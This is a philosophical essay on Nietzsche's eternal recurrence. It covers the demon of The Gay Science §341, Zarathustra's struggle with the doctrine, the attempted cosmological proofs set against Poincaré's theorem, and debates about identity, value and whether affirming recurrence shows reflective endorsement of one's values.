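# Nietzsche's eternal recurrence as a test of one's values

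## The demon's question and its development in Zarathustra

Eternal recurrence is the idea that everything, including one's own life, repeats endlessly in the same order with nothing changed. Ancient writers attribute it to the Pythagoreans and to the Stoics, who thought that fire periodically destroys the world and that the same world then comes back. Most people now meet the idea through the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). He trained as a classicist, and the philosopher Jenkins points out in *Time and Personal Identity in Nietzsche's Theory of Eternal Recurrence* that he knew these forerunners well. Nietzsche put the idea to a new use in *The Gay Science* (1882), a book of numbered sections, where he has a demon announce it to the reader and asks how the reader would take the news. He then built *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), a philosophical novel in four parts,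 around a hero who needs most of the story to accept the idea.

Nietzsche was interested in the affirmation of life, which means saying yes to life as it is, including its suffering, and not merely putting up with it. Scholars disagree about whether the demon's question is a good test of this affirmation and whether Nietzsche thought the demon was telling the truth.

### The Gay Science §341

In the first edition, the demon appears in the second-to-last section, and the sections on either side help explain his role. In §340, on the death of Socrates, Nietzsche praises Socrates up to his last words, in which he tells his friend Crito that they owe a cock to Asclepius. Greeks gave a cock to Asclepius, the god of medicine, in thanks for a cure, so Nietzsche takes Socrates to mean that life is an illness and death the recovery. On this reading, Socrates lived cheerfully in full view of Athens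 but hid his negative judgment of life, which suggests that even seventy years of cheerfulness may not show what a person thinks of living.

§341 offers a way to uncover the hidden verdict. The demon comes "into thy loneliest loneliness", in Thomas Common's old translation, which *Selected Readings from and on Friedrich Nietzsche's "Eternal Recurrence"* reprints. Socrates died among friends, but you hear the demon's question with nobody to impress or reassure, so you answer only to yourself.

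The demon then says that you will have to live this life, as you live it now and have lived it, once more and innumerable times more. There will be "nothing new in it". Every pain, joy, thought and sigh will return in the same order, along with the spider in the room, the moonlight between the trees, and the demon himself. You therefore cannot hope to do better next time, and you will not remember this life when it returns, because the memory would be something new. The demon gives no evidence, and Nietzsche does not ask whether you would believe the claim.

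Nietzsche asks how you would react and describes two possibilities. You might throw yourself down, gnash your teeth and curse the demon. Or you might once have lived through a "tremendous moment" in which you would have called him a god and his message divine. Nietzsche leaves out indifference, which seems sensible to some philosophers. Oddly, the second reaction depends on a single moment, as if one good enough hour could make a person want all the others back. Nietzsche returned to that thought in *Zarathustra*.

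If the thought took hold of you, Nietzsche writes, it would transform or perhaps crush you, and the question "Dost thou want this once more, and also for innumerable times?" would lie on everything you do as the heaviest burden. Some readers have found a rule for choosing actions in this sentence, but Nietzsche goes on to ask how well disposed you would have to become to yourself and to life to long for nothing more than this "last eternal sanctioning and sealing". This shifts the subject from what you would say tonight to what sort of person you would have to become. Earlier in the same part of the book, in §276, he had named this attitude *amor fati*, or love of fate, and had made it his New Year's wish to learn to see what is necessary in things as beautiful.

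Nietzsche leaves the closing question open. In §342 he introduces Zarathustra, a hermit named after the ancient Persian prophet, who decides after ten years in the mountains to go back down among people. He reused the section, almost word for word, to open his next book.

The thought was about a year old by then. In *Ecce Homo*, his 1888 autobiography, Nietzsche recalls that the idea came to him in August 1881, when he was walking through the woods beside Lake Silvaplana in the Swiss Alps and stopped at a great pyramid-shaped rock. He wrote a note about it, with the words "6000 feet beyond man and time" underneath. Sinhababu, in *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence*, observes that the rock is within an hour's walk of the village where Nietzsche dated the note, so he probably wrote it the same day. The note already contains much of the later material. In it Nietzsche calls recurrence "the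 new weight", the image that became the title of §341. He also worries that anyone who feels much compassion for the past sufferings of mankind will be unable to say yes to their return.

### Zarathustra learns to want it

At the start of the novel, Zarathustra has a different message. He walks into a market town and tells the crowd about the overhuman (*Übermensch*, "superman" in older translations), whom he presents as humanity's goal. Man, he says, is a rope stretched between the animal and the overhuman. The crowd, which has come to see a tightrope walker, laughs at Zarathustra. He then tries to shame them by describing the last men, contented people who no longer pursue any difficult goal. The last men find both ruling and obeying too much trouble. They take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams, and they say they have discovered happiness. The crowd shouts back that it wants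 to become like the last men and that Zarathustra can keep the overhuman.

This matters for recurrence because it shows what Zarathustra cares about. He has hopes for the future and a low opinion of the present, so the thought that everything returns is awkward for him.

Zarathustra first approaches recurrence through the past. In "On Redemption", late in the second part, he tells his disciples that the will is a liberator but also a prisoner, because it can shape the future but cannot change the past. He calls "it was" the stone that the will cannot roll away. The frustrated will turns to revenge, which he defines as its "ill will against time". He thinks this resentment led people to regard suffering, and eventually existence itself, as punishment. To be free of it, one would have to turn every "it was" into "thus I willed it". Zarathustra asks who could teach the will to will backwards,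 then breaks off with a look of terror.

Nietzsche does not say what frightened Zarathustra. Sinhababu argues that recurrence first becomes clear to him at this moment. If everything returns, the past also lies ahead, so someone who wills the whole cycle wills the past too, along with the endless return of every horror in the cycle. This reading fits a scene two chapters later, in which a voiceless voice tells Zarathustra that he knows something but will not say it, and he admits this. Willing backwards in this sense cannot alter what happened, only Zarathustra's attitude to it.

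Zarathustra finally speaks of recurrence in "The Vision and the Riddle", to sailors on a ship. In his vision he climbs a mountain path with a dwarf, the "spirit of gravity", who sits on his shoulder and discourages him. They come to a gateway with "Moment" written over it, where two lanes meet, one running back for an eternity and the other running forward for an eternity. Zarathustra asks whether the lanes oppose each other forever, and the dwarf mutters that time itself is a circle. Zarathustra angrily tells him not to make things too easy for himself. He argues that because an eternity lies behind us, whatever can happen must already have happened, including this moment. And since all things are bound together, this moment draws after it everything that is to come, including itself. The spider and the moonlight from §341 also appear in the scene.

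Then a dog howls and the scene changes. A young shepherd lies choking, with a heavy black snake hanging out of his mouth. Zarathustra pulls at it but cannot get it out, so he shouts at the shepherd to bite. The shepherd bites off the head, spits it away and jumps up transformed, laughing as no human being has ever laughed. This scene builds on the one at the gateway, where the dwarf already knows the doctrine and is untroubled by it. The snake stands for the harder task that remains after understanding the argument.

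"The Convalescent" explains the snake. Back in his cave, Zarathustra summons his "most abysmal thought", collapses in disgust, and cannot eat or get up for seven days. He says afterwards that his disgust with man had crawled into his throat, and above all the thought that "the small man" returns eternally. This is understandably the worst part for him, because even if the overhuman comes, the last men will return too, and no victory over them will be final.

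Zarathustra's animals, an eagle and a serpent, try to cheer him up by reciting the doctrine as a kind of song about the wheel of being. He calls them buffoons and barrel organs. Some interpreters conclude that the animals have the doctrine wrong, and the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze held that small, reactive people will not return. Sinhababu replies that Zarathustra never corrects what the animals say and objects only to how easily they came to a thought that nearly killed him. They say he will return "not to a new life or a better life or a similar life" but to this one, in its greatest and its smallest. Sinhababu's reading seems right, because Zarathustra would have had no reason to spend a week in bed over the doctrine if small people did not return.

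The third part ends with a love song, "The Seven Seals." Its seven verses are about what Zarathustra has loved in his life, such as seafaring, dancing and sitting on broken churches, and each ends with "For I love you, O eternity!" He calls recurrence a wedding ring. The title comes from the Book of Revelation, where breaking seven seals brings on the end of the world, whereas Zarathustra wants the world he has known to come back. The title also recalls the "sealing" in the last line of §341.

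"The Drunken Song", near the end of the fourth part, contains the nearest thing in the novel to an argument for saying yes to recurrence. Zarathustra is hosting a group of gloomy guests, the "higher men". One of them, the ugliest man, announces that for the sake of this one day he is content to have lived his whole life, and that he will say to death: "Was that life? Well then! Once more!" Zarathustra then tells the guests that whoever has said yes to a single joy has said yes to all woe as well, because all things are entangled. Anyone who wants a joy to return must also want the return of everything that led up to it.

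This repeats the "tremendous moment" of §341 and adds a reason for wanting everything back. But if you want one evening of your life back, and that evening depended on everything before it, Sinhababu notes that you then desire the rest as a means to the evening, and that this desire may be much weaker than your aversion to the suffering involved. Accepting the woe for the sake of the joy also falls short of what Nietzsche asks for at the end of §341, which is to long for the whole and for nothing more than the whole.

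He kept to the stronger demand in later books. In *Beyond Good and Evil* §56 (1886), he describes the most world-affirming human being as someone who has come to terms with whatever was and is, and also wants it again for all eternity, "shouting insatiably *da capo*", the musical instruction to repeat from the beginning. In *Ecce Homo*, he calls eternal recurrence the "highest formula of affirmation" that anyone can attain. His formula for human greatness in the same book is *amor fati*, which means wanting nothing to be different, forward or backward, in all eternity.

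### Did Nietzsche think that the world repeats?

In his notebooks Nietzsche tried to prove that it does. The best-known attempt dates from the spring of 1888, and his editors later printed it as §1066 of *The Will to Power*, a book that they put together from his notes after his collapse. (In the standard critical edition, the KSA, it is note 13:14[188]. Sinhababu's draft has 11:38[12], but Neves (2016), in *Nietzsche for physicists*, follows the critical edition and shows that 38[12] is a different note, from 1885, in which Nietzsche calls the world "a monster of force".)

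The argument assumes that the world contains a fixed quantity of force and a fixed number of centres of force, so it can take on only a finite number of total states. It also assumes that time is infinite and that each state determines the next. Nietzsche concludes that the world is a circular movement that has already repeated itself infinitely often, and he compares it to a great game of dice.

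A toy world of five states, which Jenkins uses for a related purpose, makes the steps easier to follow. Each state, S1 to S5, has exactly one possible successor. Once the world has gone through all five in order, no new state is left, so the sixth must be one of the five. If it is S1, then S2 must come next, because S1 always leads to S2, and the series repeats in the same order for ever. Without determinism the states would still come back, but S1 might lead to S2 on one occasion and to S4 on another, so nobody could count on getting the same life twice.

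If S5 leads back to S3 instead of S1, the world repeats S3, S4 and S5 forever, and S1 and S2 happen only once. An infinite past rules this out, since a world that has always been running has no initial stretch before the cycle, and Zarathustra does put an eternity on both sides of his gateway. Nietzsche also writes that every possible combination must occur. This does not follow, because a world might cycle through three of its five possible states and never reach the other two, but he needs only the weaker claim that whatever does happen happens again.

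The first premise is the weak one. The German philosopher and sociologist Georg Simmel showed this by imagining three wheels of equal size on one axle, each with a mark on its rim. The marks start lined up, and the wheels turn at speeds n, 2n and n/π. The first two marks are back at the start together only when the first wheel has made a whole number of turns, k. By then the third wheel has made k/π turns, which is never a whole number because π is irrational, so the three marks never line up at the start again. A finite amount of matter can have infinitely many states, because a wheel can be at infinitely many angles, so a world can have very few parts, obey fixed laws and last forever without repeating itself.

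The wheels do come close, though. After 22 turns of the first wheel the third has made about 7.003, and after 355 turns it has made about 113.00001. In 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré proved a general theorem about such near misses. It applies to any mechanical system whose possible states fill a finite volume (in the abstract space that has one point for each state) and whose motion carries any region of that space into another of equal volume. From almost every starting state, such a system will return infinitely many times to within any distance you choose of where it began.

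Neves and Sinhababu both stress that Poincaré's recurrence theorem resembles Nietzsche's argument, and both arguments do start from conserved quantities and endless time and conclude that there is recurrence. But Poincaré proves only that a system returns close to an earlier state, while Nietzsche wants exact returns. This difference matters because two almost identical states can drift apart, so a near return need not lead to the same history again. Sinhababu attributes the difference to determinism, which he thinks Nietzsche assumes and Poincaré does not. This looks like a mistake, since the version of the theorem he quotes is about systems that obey dynamical equations, and those are just as deterministic as Nietzsche's. Poincaré also has to assume a finite volume, because conservation of energy does not guarantee one. For example, a gas can conserve its energy while spreading forever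 into empty space.

The universe appears to be more like the gas, because it is expanding, so Sinhababu concludes that recurrence as Nietzsche imagined it is extremely unlikely. Neves is more open to the idea and points to models in which the universe repeatedly contracts and expands. Even in these models, nothing guarantees that any two cycles would be alike.

Recurrence also raises a conceptual puzzle. Suppose the five states form a closed loop and time is only the order of states. Then S1 occurs only once, on a circle of time five states long, and the demon's "innumerable times" seems to lose its meaning. Jenkins makes sense of the phrase by attributing to Nietzsche two kinds of time, an objective time that is circular and a lived time that is linear, and concedes that this is a lot to accept.

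Nietzsche may never have meant recurrence as physics. Alexander Nehamas, in an influential 1985 book, held that recurrence "has little if anything to do with the nature of the universe". Maudemarie Clark agrees that one can take up the demon's question in imagination without asking whether his message is true. Most recent scholars side with them, and they have two good reasons. In print, Nietzsche has a demon, a dwarf and talking animals announce the doctrine, and he keeps the proofs in his notebooks. The proofs are also bad, so it seems more charitable not to attribute them to him.

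Paul Loeb, Robin Small and Sinhababu think that this dismisses the cosmology too easily. In §109 of *The Gay Science*, well before the demon appears, Nietzsche writes in his own voice that "the whole musical box repeats eternally its tune". In *Ecce Homo* he defines the doctrine as the "infinitely repeated circular course of all things", which describes the world rather than anyone's attitude to it. The likeness to Poincaré also weakens the appeal to charity, since an idea that a great mathematician was about to make respectable was no embarrassment in the 1880s. Nietzsche also planned for years to write a book on recurrence.

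Sinhababu takes a middle position, that Nietzsche considered recurrence a live scientific possibility, hoped it was true, and knew he could not show it. This seems to fit the evidence best. A plan for a book does not establish a settled belief, and one remark about a musical box is weak evidence for a cosmological belief, but Nietzsche is unlikely to have still been trying to prove recurrence in 1888 if he thought it was only a parable. Sinhababu also points to a scene late in the third part of *Zarathustra* in which Life, portrayed as a woman, complains that Zarathustra means to leave her soon. He whispers something in her ear, and she answers that nobody knows that. Nietzsche does not tell us what Zarathustra whispered, though many readers suppose that he promised to return.

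## What makes endless repetition hard to affirm

Nietzsche expects the demon's news to crush or delight people, but some philosophers think it should do neither. Ivan Soll wrote in 1973 that the infinite repetition of one's pleasure or pain "should actually be a matter of complete indifference". Sinhababu quotes two later philosophers who agree with Soll. Kathleen Higgins says that even if the doctrine were true, "nothing in our lives would be any different", and Aaron Ridley asks, "Why care?"

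The objection relies on the demon's own terms. Memory does not carry over from one recurrence to the next, as Bernd Magnus explains in *Nietzsche's Existential Imperative* (1978), so a toothache in the next round will hurt as much as it did in this one, with no added distress at having to suffer it again. Nobody will ever feel the combined pain of two or more rounds.

Higgins's remark is true, but it is not enough to support her conclusion. News about what comes after this life can matter a great deal without changing anything in it, as anyone who believes in hell would agree. Forgetting does not obviously help either. Most people would be frightened tonight if they knew that a surgeon would operate on them tomorrow without an anaesthetic, even if a drug would first erase all their memory of today. They would be frightened because they think they will be the person on the table, whereas it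 is less clear that they will be the person in the next recurrence.

### Will the person who returns be you?

This worry is older than Nietzsche. Jenkins finds it among the Stoics, who asked whether the "I" of one world-cycle is numerically the same as the "I" of another, and in the Roman poet Lucretius, who thought that the same particles might come together again but that a break would separate the new person from the old. Two copies of a newspaper can be exactly alike and still be two things. Similarly, a repeating cosmos guarantees only that someone exactly like you will live, while the demon says that *you* will live again.

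Jenkins answers on Nietzsche's behalf that the demon also promises the return of "this moment". If the moment itself returns, you and your successor live at the same time, and nothing else distinguishes you. He concludes that the person who returns is you, by the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things that share every property are the same thing.

This requires time to be circular, which brings back the puzzle that nothing in circular time happens twice. Jenkins remarks that if you asked the demon exactly when your life would recur, he would have to guess that it is happening right now. Jenkins's appeal to a second, lived time would restore the repetitions, but he admits in a note that it may undermine the claim that the very same things return.

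Hennig (2021), in *Eternal Return, Non-Temporal*, thinks that every temporal reading of the doctrine faces a dilemma. If time is circular, nothing happens more than once, and if it is not, what comes back is only an exact double. He concludes that the doctrine is not about succession in time, and treats eternity as a dimension at right angles to time. That is a drastic solution, given that the demon says "once more and innumerable times more", which suggests succession in time.

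One could also accept that the people who return are only doubles of us. Sinhababu suggests in a note that a close enough return would do, citing the English philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival depends on psychology. But Parfit meant memories and intentions that carry over from one time to the next, and none carry over between cycles. So if the returning people are doubles, you may have no selfish reason to dread their pains or look forward to their pleasures.

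You might mind recurrence even if the person who lives your life in the next cycle isn't you. Zarathustra is sick at the thought that the small man will return, and he would hardly feel better if each small man were a new person. Someone who pities the people in the next cycle also has a reason to mind. Personal identity matters most in the part of the debate that treats recurrence as a kind of afterlife.

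### Adding up the rounds

Sinhababu replies to Soll that recurrence multiplies the value of your existence by infinity. If your life is good overall, you get infinite goodness, as in heaven, and if it is bad overall, you get something like hell. He thinks the intensity of a feeling should match the value of its object, so both reactions Nietzsche imagines, gnashing your teeth and crying "You are a god," are reasonable. Human beings cannot feel infinite joy or horror, but their strongest feelings come closest.

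The arithmetic is easy to try out. Take three lives that contain the following amounts of good and bad in each round:

| Good | Bad | Net per round | Ratio of good to bad | Net after 1,000 rounds | Net without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | +10 | 1.5 | +10,000 | +∞ |
| 21 | 20 | +1 | 1.05 | +1,000 | +∞ |
| 20 | 21 | −1 | 0.95 | −1,000 | −∞ |

Repetition leaves the ratio of good to bad unchanged. A thousand rounds of the first life contain 30,000 units of good and 20,000 of bad, which is still three to two. But the totals grow, so the small difference between +1 and −1 becomes the difference between something immensely good and something immensely bad.

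In the last column, the +10 life and the +1 life have the same total, so simple infinite totals can't be used to rank the first above the second. This is awkward for Sinhababu, who also holds that recurrence makes every decision infinitely important. If a reckless choice turns your +10 life into a +1 life, the total is still infinite, so by this count you have lost nothing. Only choices that move a life across zero would matter.

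The natural fix is to compare the two lives after the same number of rounds. After *n* rounds the +10 life is ahead by 9*n*, a lead that grows without limit, so it counts as the better life. The reckless choice then matters again too. But this method ranks the lives in the same order as a single round did.

A related puzzle is how to total an eternity of joys and woes. Each adds up to infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Depending on how they are grouped, even a bad life can look infinitely good. In the −1 life, for example, setting the joys of two rounds (40) against the woes of one (21) leaves +19, and this can be repeated forever because neither the joys nor the woes run out. Sinhababu blocks this by insisting on counting joys and woes in the order they happen and in whole lives, which he considers the natural units for evaluating an existence. Counted that way,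 the −1 life loses a point every round.

Someone might also deny that a second round of the same life adds as much as the first. Sinhababu answers that if one happy day improves a life, an identical one should improve it equally, and that a taste for novelty is no objection when you cannot remember the first day. This is plausible for pleasures but less so for achievements, since discovering something twice does not seem twice as good as discovering it once. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), wonders whether endless "forgetful repetition" is what anyone wanted from immortality.

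In his first note on recurrence, Nietzsche considers weighing joy against suffering. He writes that "an absolute excess of joy must be demonstrated", and that the alternative is annihilation. A few lines later he breaks off with a "no!", because the past will return whether or not joy outweighs suffering.

Sinhababu's reply seems to defeat the claim that endless repetition could not matter, at least for someone who accepts that the returning person is them. But it explains too little of what Nietzsche describes. If we simply add up the good and bad in a life, a person whose life is barely worth living has as much reason to call the demon a god as anyone else, whereas Nietzsche suggests in §341 that this takes a tremendous moment. The reply also gives no one a reason to change their verdict on their life. People who thought that their life was good on balance should now think so more emphatically,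 and it is hard to see why any of them would despair.

### Harder than living once

In *What makes the affirmation of life difficult?*, Katsafanas (2020) reports that he has discussed affirmation with hundreds of students and dozens of philosophers, and that by far the most common view is that life, for all its faults, is worth affirming. Yet Nietzsche thinks that the demon might devastate even a thoughtful person who holds this view and has faced the horrors of existence. Katsafanas therefore requires any reading of recurrence to explain why a recurring life is harder to affirm than a single one.

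Suffering alone does not explain why endless repetition is hard to affirm. Arthur Schopenhauer, the German pessimist whom Nietzsche spent much of his career answering, thought suffering was enough to condemn even one life, so recurrence would give him no new objection. Someone who accepts the suffering in one life for the sake of what redeems it would find the same balance between the two in every repetition. Katsafanas calls it incoherent to accept that balance once and reject it when it repeats.

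Nehamas has a more intricate answer. As Katsafanas explains it, every property you have is equally essential to who you are, so any change to your life, however small, would produce a different person. Nehamas reaches this view through fiction, and *Eternal Recurrence, Identity and Literary Characters* (2010) describes his proposal that literary characters serve as models for ourselves. If you want your life again, then, you must want all of it, including the parts you regret, because a life without them would not be yours. This explains well why the demon doesn't offer you your life with changes.

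If everything in your life is connected, that is as true of one life as of infinitely many, so the connection can't explain why repetition is hard to affirm. Katsafanas imagines a demon who never mentions recurrence and tells a shallow optimist that the life he enjoys depends on massacres, disease and war. This is hard to hear even without repetition. Katsafanas also doubts that Nietzsche was thinking chiefly of the reader's personal regrets. A bad marriage or a long illness might stop some people from affirming recurrence, but Zarathustra shows no interest in his own past mistakes and instead cannot stand the rabble.

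In Bernard Reginster's 2006 account, repetition itself makes recurrence hard to affirm. He thinks that philosophers since Plato, like Christians, have valued permanence and looked down on whatever changes. If everything recurs, no achievement can be permanent, because time will undo it. To welcome recurrence, you would have to learn to value becoming for its own sake, as Reginster thinks creative people do when they reach one goal and move on to the next.

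Katsafanas replies with the example of a scientist who is a few years away from a vaccine that will save thousands of lives. If she learns that time will one day start again and the disease will return, he sees no reason why she should mind, since the vaccine will still save those lives. She would mind if the world were going to end the day after her discovery, but not if it were going to end a hundred years later. He thinks most people want only this modest kind of permanence, and activities such as swimming or reading a novel do not require even that.

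The example works because the scientist wants to save people. If she wanted to rid the world of the disease for good, the same news would mean she could never succeed. Some people do have aims like that. Sinhababu and Teng (2019), in *Loving the Eternal Recurrence*, mention Christians whose lives get their meaning from a heaven that would now never come, and political activists who want a future without oppression. Reginster's reading fits these people, but it is too narrow to explain what would trouble everyone.

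Katsafanas thinks another answer, which Jenkins proposed in a 2020 paper, comes closer to the truth. According to Jenkins, Nietzsche traces pessimism to a need for revenge, and vengeful people are obsessed with the past. Such a person can still affirm life by treating the future as compensation for old injuries. But if life recurs, the future contains those injuries again, so it can no longer compensate for them. This answer meets the requirement because a vengeful person could affirm a single life but not a recurring one.

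However, some vengeful people would be delighted by eternal recurrence. Katsafanas describes a resentful priest in Roman times who lives to harm the warrior nobles and bring down their morality. If he enjoys the work enough, he would welcome the nobles' endless return because it gives him endless opportunities to harm them. Wanting to hurt someone is different from wanting them not to exist, and the priest needs his enemies. Jenkins could reply that the priest must also relive his original humiliations, but these need not outweigh the pleasure. The example leaves open whether many of the people who do despair at recurrence are vengeful.

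Katsafanas concludes that recurrence is hard to bear because of the wish to get rid of something. He calls affirmation conditional if it depends on some feature of life being possible to eliminate, and unconditional if you affirm life just as it is. If you live only once, you can imagine that the thing you hate will one day be gone, or at least that its removal is under way, but if your life recurs, that thing always comes back. People whose affirmation depended on its removal will find that they can no longer affirm life, though they may never have noticed the condition.

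Zarathustra's love of life depends on a future without small people, which recurrence rules out. In the second part of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, he calls life a well of joy that the rabble poisons, and he copes by moving to heights where the rabble cannot drink. He tells his disciples that he finds the present and the past unendurable and would not know how to live if he could not foresee what must come.

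Katsafanas thinks that ambitious people are especially prone to conditional affirmation. The more someone cares about a distant goal, the more the present looks like a defective stage on the way to it. Schopenhauer similarly wrote that most people look back at the end of their lives and discover that they have lived *ad interim*, waiting for a life that was already going by. The last men do not have this problem because they have no such goals, and Katsafanas expects them to treat the demon as a mild diversion.

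### Is the requirement fair?

Katsafanas complains that Nehamas's reading makes recurrence superfluous, since one could raise the same problem without it. A similar complaint applies to Katsafanas's own reading. A demon could expose Zarathustra's conditional affirmation just as well by telling him that, in a world that runs only once, there will be small people for as long as there are people. Katsafanas could answer that recurrence covers every hated thing at once, so the demon does not need to know what you hate. That is a good answer, but it makes recurrence a convenient way of bringing out a problem that one could also raise without it, and Katsafanas does not accept that role for recurrence in Nehamas's reading.

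Sinhababu and Teng say that contemplating your one life can produce the same response "to a smaller degree", and that recurrence magnifies it. Magnus thinks the idea is mainly useful as a diagnosis, because we learn by picturing recurrence what affirmation is and how far we are from it. On views like these, someone who recoils from the demon's message may already have been rejecting their life before hearing it.

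The order of *The Gay Science* supports them. The demon comes right after the section claiming that Socrates seemed cheerful but secretly judged life to be a disease, so it makes sense that Nietzsche would want a question that is harder to answer cheerfully. Katsafanas tries to exclude this kind of case by stipulating that his affirmer has no illusions. But §341 doesn't include this condition, and Katsafanas grants that much apparent affirmation might turn out to be self-deception.

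Nehamas, Reginster and Jenkins do not seem to have replied to Katsafanas in print. The nearest thing to a defence of them is in Hassan's review of the volume in which the paper appeared. He objects that Katsafanas leaves out the nineteenth-century dispute over pessimism, in which both sides routinely judged the worth of life by asking whether one would live one's own again. Schopenhauer, for instance, had written that no sincere person in possession of his faculties would want to. Nietzsche may have taken over this familiar question to give the opposite answer as forcefully as he could. In that case, his readers needed only an intuitive idea of living their lives again, and recurrence did not have to contain a new difficulty. Hassan nevertheless thinks that Katsafanas has shifted the burden of proof onto his rivals.

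A fairer, weaker requirement would be that a reading explain why the demon's question reveals something that "Do you like your life?" does not. Nehamas's reading can do this. People who answer the ordinary question tend to think of the good parts of their lives, or of the life they expect to have once things improve, and the demon's terms rule out both.

Nehamas has more trouble explaining why the repetition must be endless. Suppose the demon had promised one exact repetition, followed by something new. This would already stop you from editing your life, which is enough for Nehamas's purposes. But Zarathustra could then put up with the small man a second time and look forward to being rid of him afterwards. Only endless repetition takes away that hope, which is a good reason to prefer Katsafanas's explanation of the week Zarathustra spends in bed.

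## Does a yes show that one endorses one's values?

If someone listens to the demon and says yes, with no hidden conditions, it is natural to think they must stand behind the values they have lived by. Philosophers call this reflective endorsement, which means standing by one's values after examining them and what they involve.

Christine Korsgaard opens *Reflective endorsement*, a chapter of her 1996 book *The Sources of Normativity*, with an epigraph from Nietzsche, in which he asks under what conditions people devised the judgments "good" and "evil" and "what value do they themselves possess?" Her problem arises because human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. On her account of Kant, we may treat the impulse as a reason only if we can endorse it on reflection, and this "is not the test of knowledge or truth". David Hume had earlier applied a similar test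 to morality itself. He argued that when we trace our moral feelings to their source, we find sympathy, and that our moral feelings approve of it.

Harry Frankfurt considered the desires we have about our own desires. In his best-known example, which Christian Rostbøll sets out, an addict who hates his addiction wants the drug but does not want to want it, so he does not endorse the desire that moves him. This raises the question of whether the higher desire must itself be endorsed by a still higher one, and so on forever. Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt tried to stop this regress with the ideas of wholeheartedness and satisfaction. Roughly, you are satisfied with a desire if you have considered it and have no wish to change it.

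Reflective endorsement differs from contentment. A contented person may never have asked whether their desires are worth having, and a doctor who is miserable working in a field hospital may still stand by every value that took her there. Reflective endorsement also differs from having the right values, since a slave-owner could examine his way of life at length and still stand by it.

### Testing actions and testing people

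The question in §341, whether you want this again innumerable times, goes back to the notebook Nietzsche kept in 1881, which Ferrer (2021) translates in *Nietzsche's notebook of 1881*. Entry 11[143] begins with the objection that if everything is necessary, I may have no say over my actions. Nietzsche answers that food, place, air and company help determine us, but that our opinions do so even more, and that the thought of recurrence will transform anyone who absorbs it. He then gives a question to ask about anything one plans to do: "Is it so that I want to do it countless times?"

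Some readers take eternal recurrence as a decision criterion, so that before each action you ask whether you would want to repeat it countless times. This gives odd results for unpleasant but sensible actions, such as having a root canal, which hardly anyone would want to repeat countless times. You might want to if you count the years without toothache that follow, but then you are judging a stretch of your life rather than a single action.

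Maudemarie Clark, who uses the label "decision criterion" in *Nietzsche on Truth and Philosophy* (1990), has a different objection. She thinks recurrence can add weight to our decisions only if it is true, or at least may be true. Nietzsche may have thought the possibility was enough, since he writes in entry 11[203] that it can shake and transform us, and points to the effect that the possibility of eternal damnation has had. But fear of hell affected people who thought hell might well exist, and few people now think that about recurrence.

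Clark instead proposes an ideal of affirmation, in which the aim is to become someone who would welcome the demon's message. This fits the closing question of §341 and does not require anyone to believe the demon. Magnus uses recurrence mainly to diagnose how far we are from affirmation. In *Nietzsche's Existential Imperative*, he thinks the doctrine can express an attitude a person already has but cannot produce it, as students discover when they understand the idea and feel no more liberated than before. If I need recurrence to help me affirm my life, I do not yet affirm it, so a yes that I have worked myself up to is poor evidence that I do.

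On Clark's reading, the case for treating the demon's question as a test of endorsement rests on three claims:

1. Your imagined reaction to the demon reveals your real attitude to your life.
2. Your attitude to your life expresses your values.
3. You fully endorse your values only if you affirm life unconditionally.

The first two claims are supposed to justify inferring endorsement from a yes. The third is needed only to infer a lack of endorsement from a no.

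### Do people know how they would react?

If you are sure that the demon is wrong, your answer may seem to commit you to nothing. Magnus pointed out that people generally stop behaving as if something were true once they have good reason to suspect that it is false. Katsafanas quotes him and replies with the example of two people who are asked whether their relationships would continue unchanged if their partners developed Alzheimer's disease. One says "of course" and the other is not sure. Even if both partners stay healthy for life, the first person is more fully committed to the relationship now.

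This is a good reply to the complaint that false scenarios have no bearing on us, because what you would do in circumstances that never arise can be part of how you feel today. But you may not know what you would do, and Katsafanas has to assume that both people answer sincerely and accurately. They have at least some evidence for their answers, since most of us have seen a family cope with dementia, but we have no such evidence about how people would react to learning that their lives recur eternally.

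The answer may also depend on your mood. Nietzsche has the demon arrive in your "loneliest loneliness", and Remhof (2018) thinks he chose this setting because profound loneliness both motivates us to transform ourselves and helps us succeed. That may be so, but a condition that changes people is a bad one for finding out what they were like before. According to Katsafanas, Remhof also thinks that severe loneliness makes a negative response much more likely. Katsafanas replies that most of us do not condemn our lives even at our darkest moments. But people can refrain from condemning their lives without wanting them back forever. It would be safer to ask people on many different days and trust only an answer that stays the same, though Nietzsche seems to think that one tremendous moment is enough.

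Robin Small doubts that the two hearers in §341 are responding to the same message. One reacts to the demon's plain statement that everything will repeat. The other finds a further message in the closing words about an eternal confirmation and seal, and Small thinks only people for whom the value of life has become a problem will notice it. If he is right, someone who curses the demon may be reacting to a dreary fact about time without judging life. What people hear in the demon's speech may itself be a sign of their attitude, but it mainly shows whether they have started to question the value of life, and people who question it can either affirm life or reject it.

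Rennesland (2026), in *Nietzsche's Ethics of Danger*, argues that rage is the more fitting reaction, because the person who calls the demon a god venerates the messenger and not the message. Nietzsche's text seems to contradict him, since that person immediately adds that he has never heard anything more divine, which praises the message. Still, Rennesland is right that people can be enraged because they have taken the thought seriously.

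### A yes with little behind it

The demon would not trouble the contented last men. Katsafanas thinks most of our contemporaries react to recurrence the same way, though he bases this on conversations and gives no figures. A last man who says yes shows that he likes his life, but it is hard to name a value he has endorsed by saying it.

One reply is that indifferent acceptance does not count as a yes. Nietzsche's test requires a person to long for nothing more than recurrence, and the last men do not long for anything very much. This reply excludes a bored last man, but an enthusiastic one might sincerely love to relive all his pleasant evenings.

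In 1881 Nietzsche seems to have been willing to let the last man pass the test. The task, according to entry 11[163], is to live so that you must wish to live again. Those who get their highest feeling from striving should strive, those who get it from rest should rest, and those who get it from obedience should obey. Nietzsche asks only that they become conscious of what gives them this feeling and be willing to use any means to get it. The demand for consciousness, which is absent from §341, brings the test much closer to reflective endorsement, because a last man who had asked himself what he most wanted and found that it was rest would at least have examined his values.

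Ambitious people can also say yes without reflection. Katsafanas thinks Nietzsche is mainly addressing people with "higher values", such as Socrates' commitment to truth, and describes these values as overriding and resistant to critical scrutiny. A person who would relive anything for the sake of such a value is devoted to it, but may never have questioned it.

A person's attitude to their life also reflects luck. Two teachers might hold the same values and endorse them equally firmly, though one has had migraines for thirty years. If only the healthy teacher wants to live her life again, the migraines explain the difference, and we learn nothing about what either teacher values.

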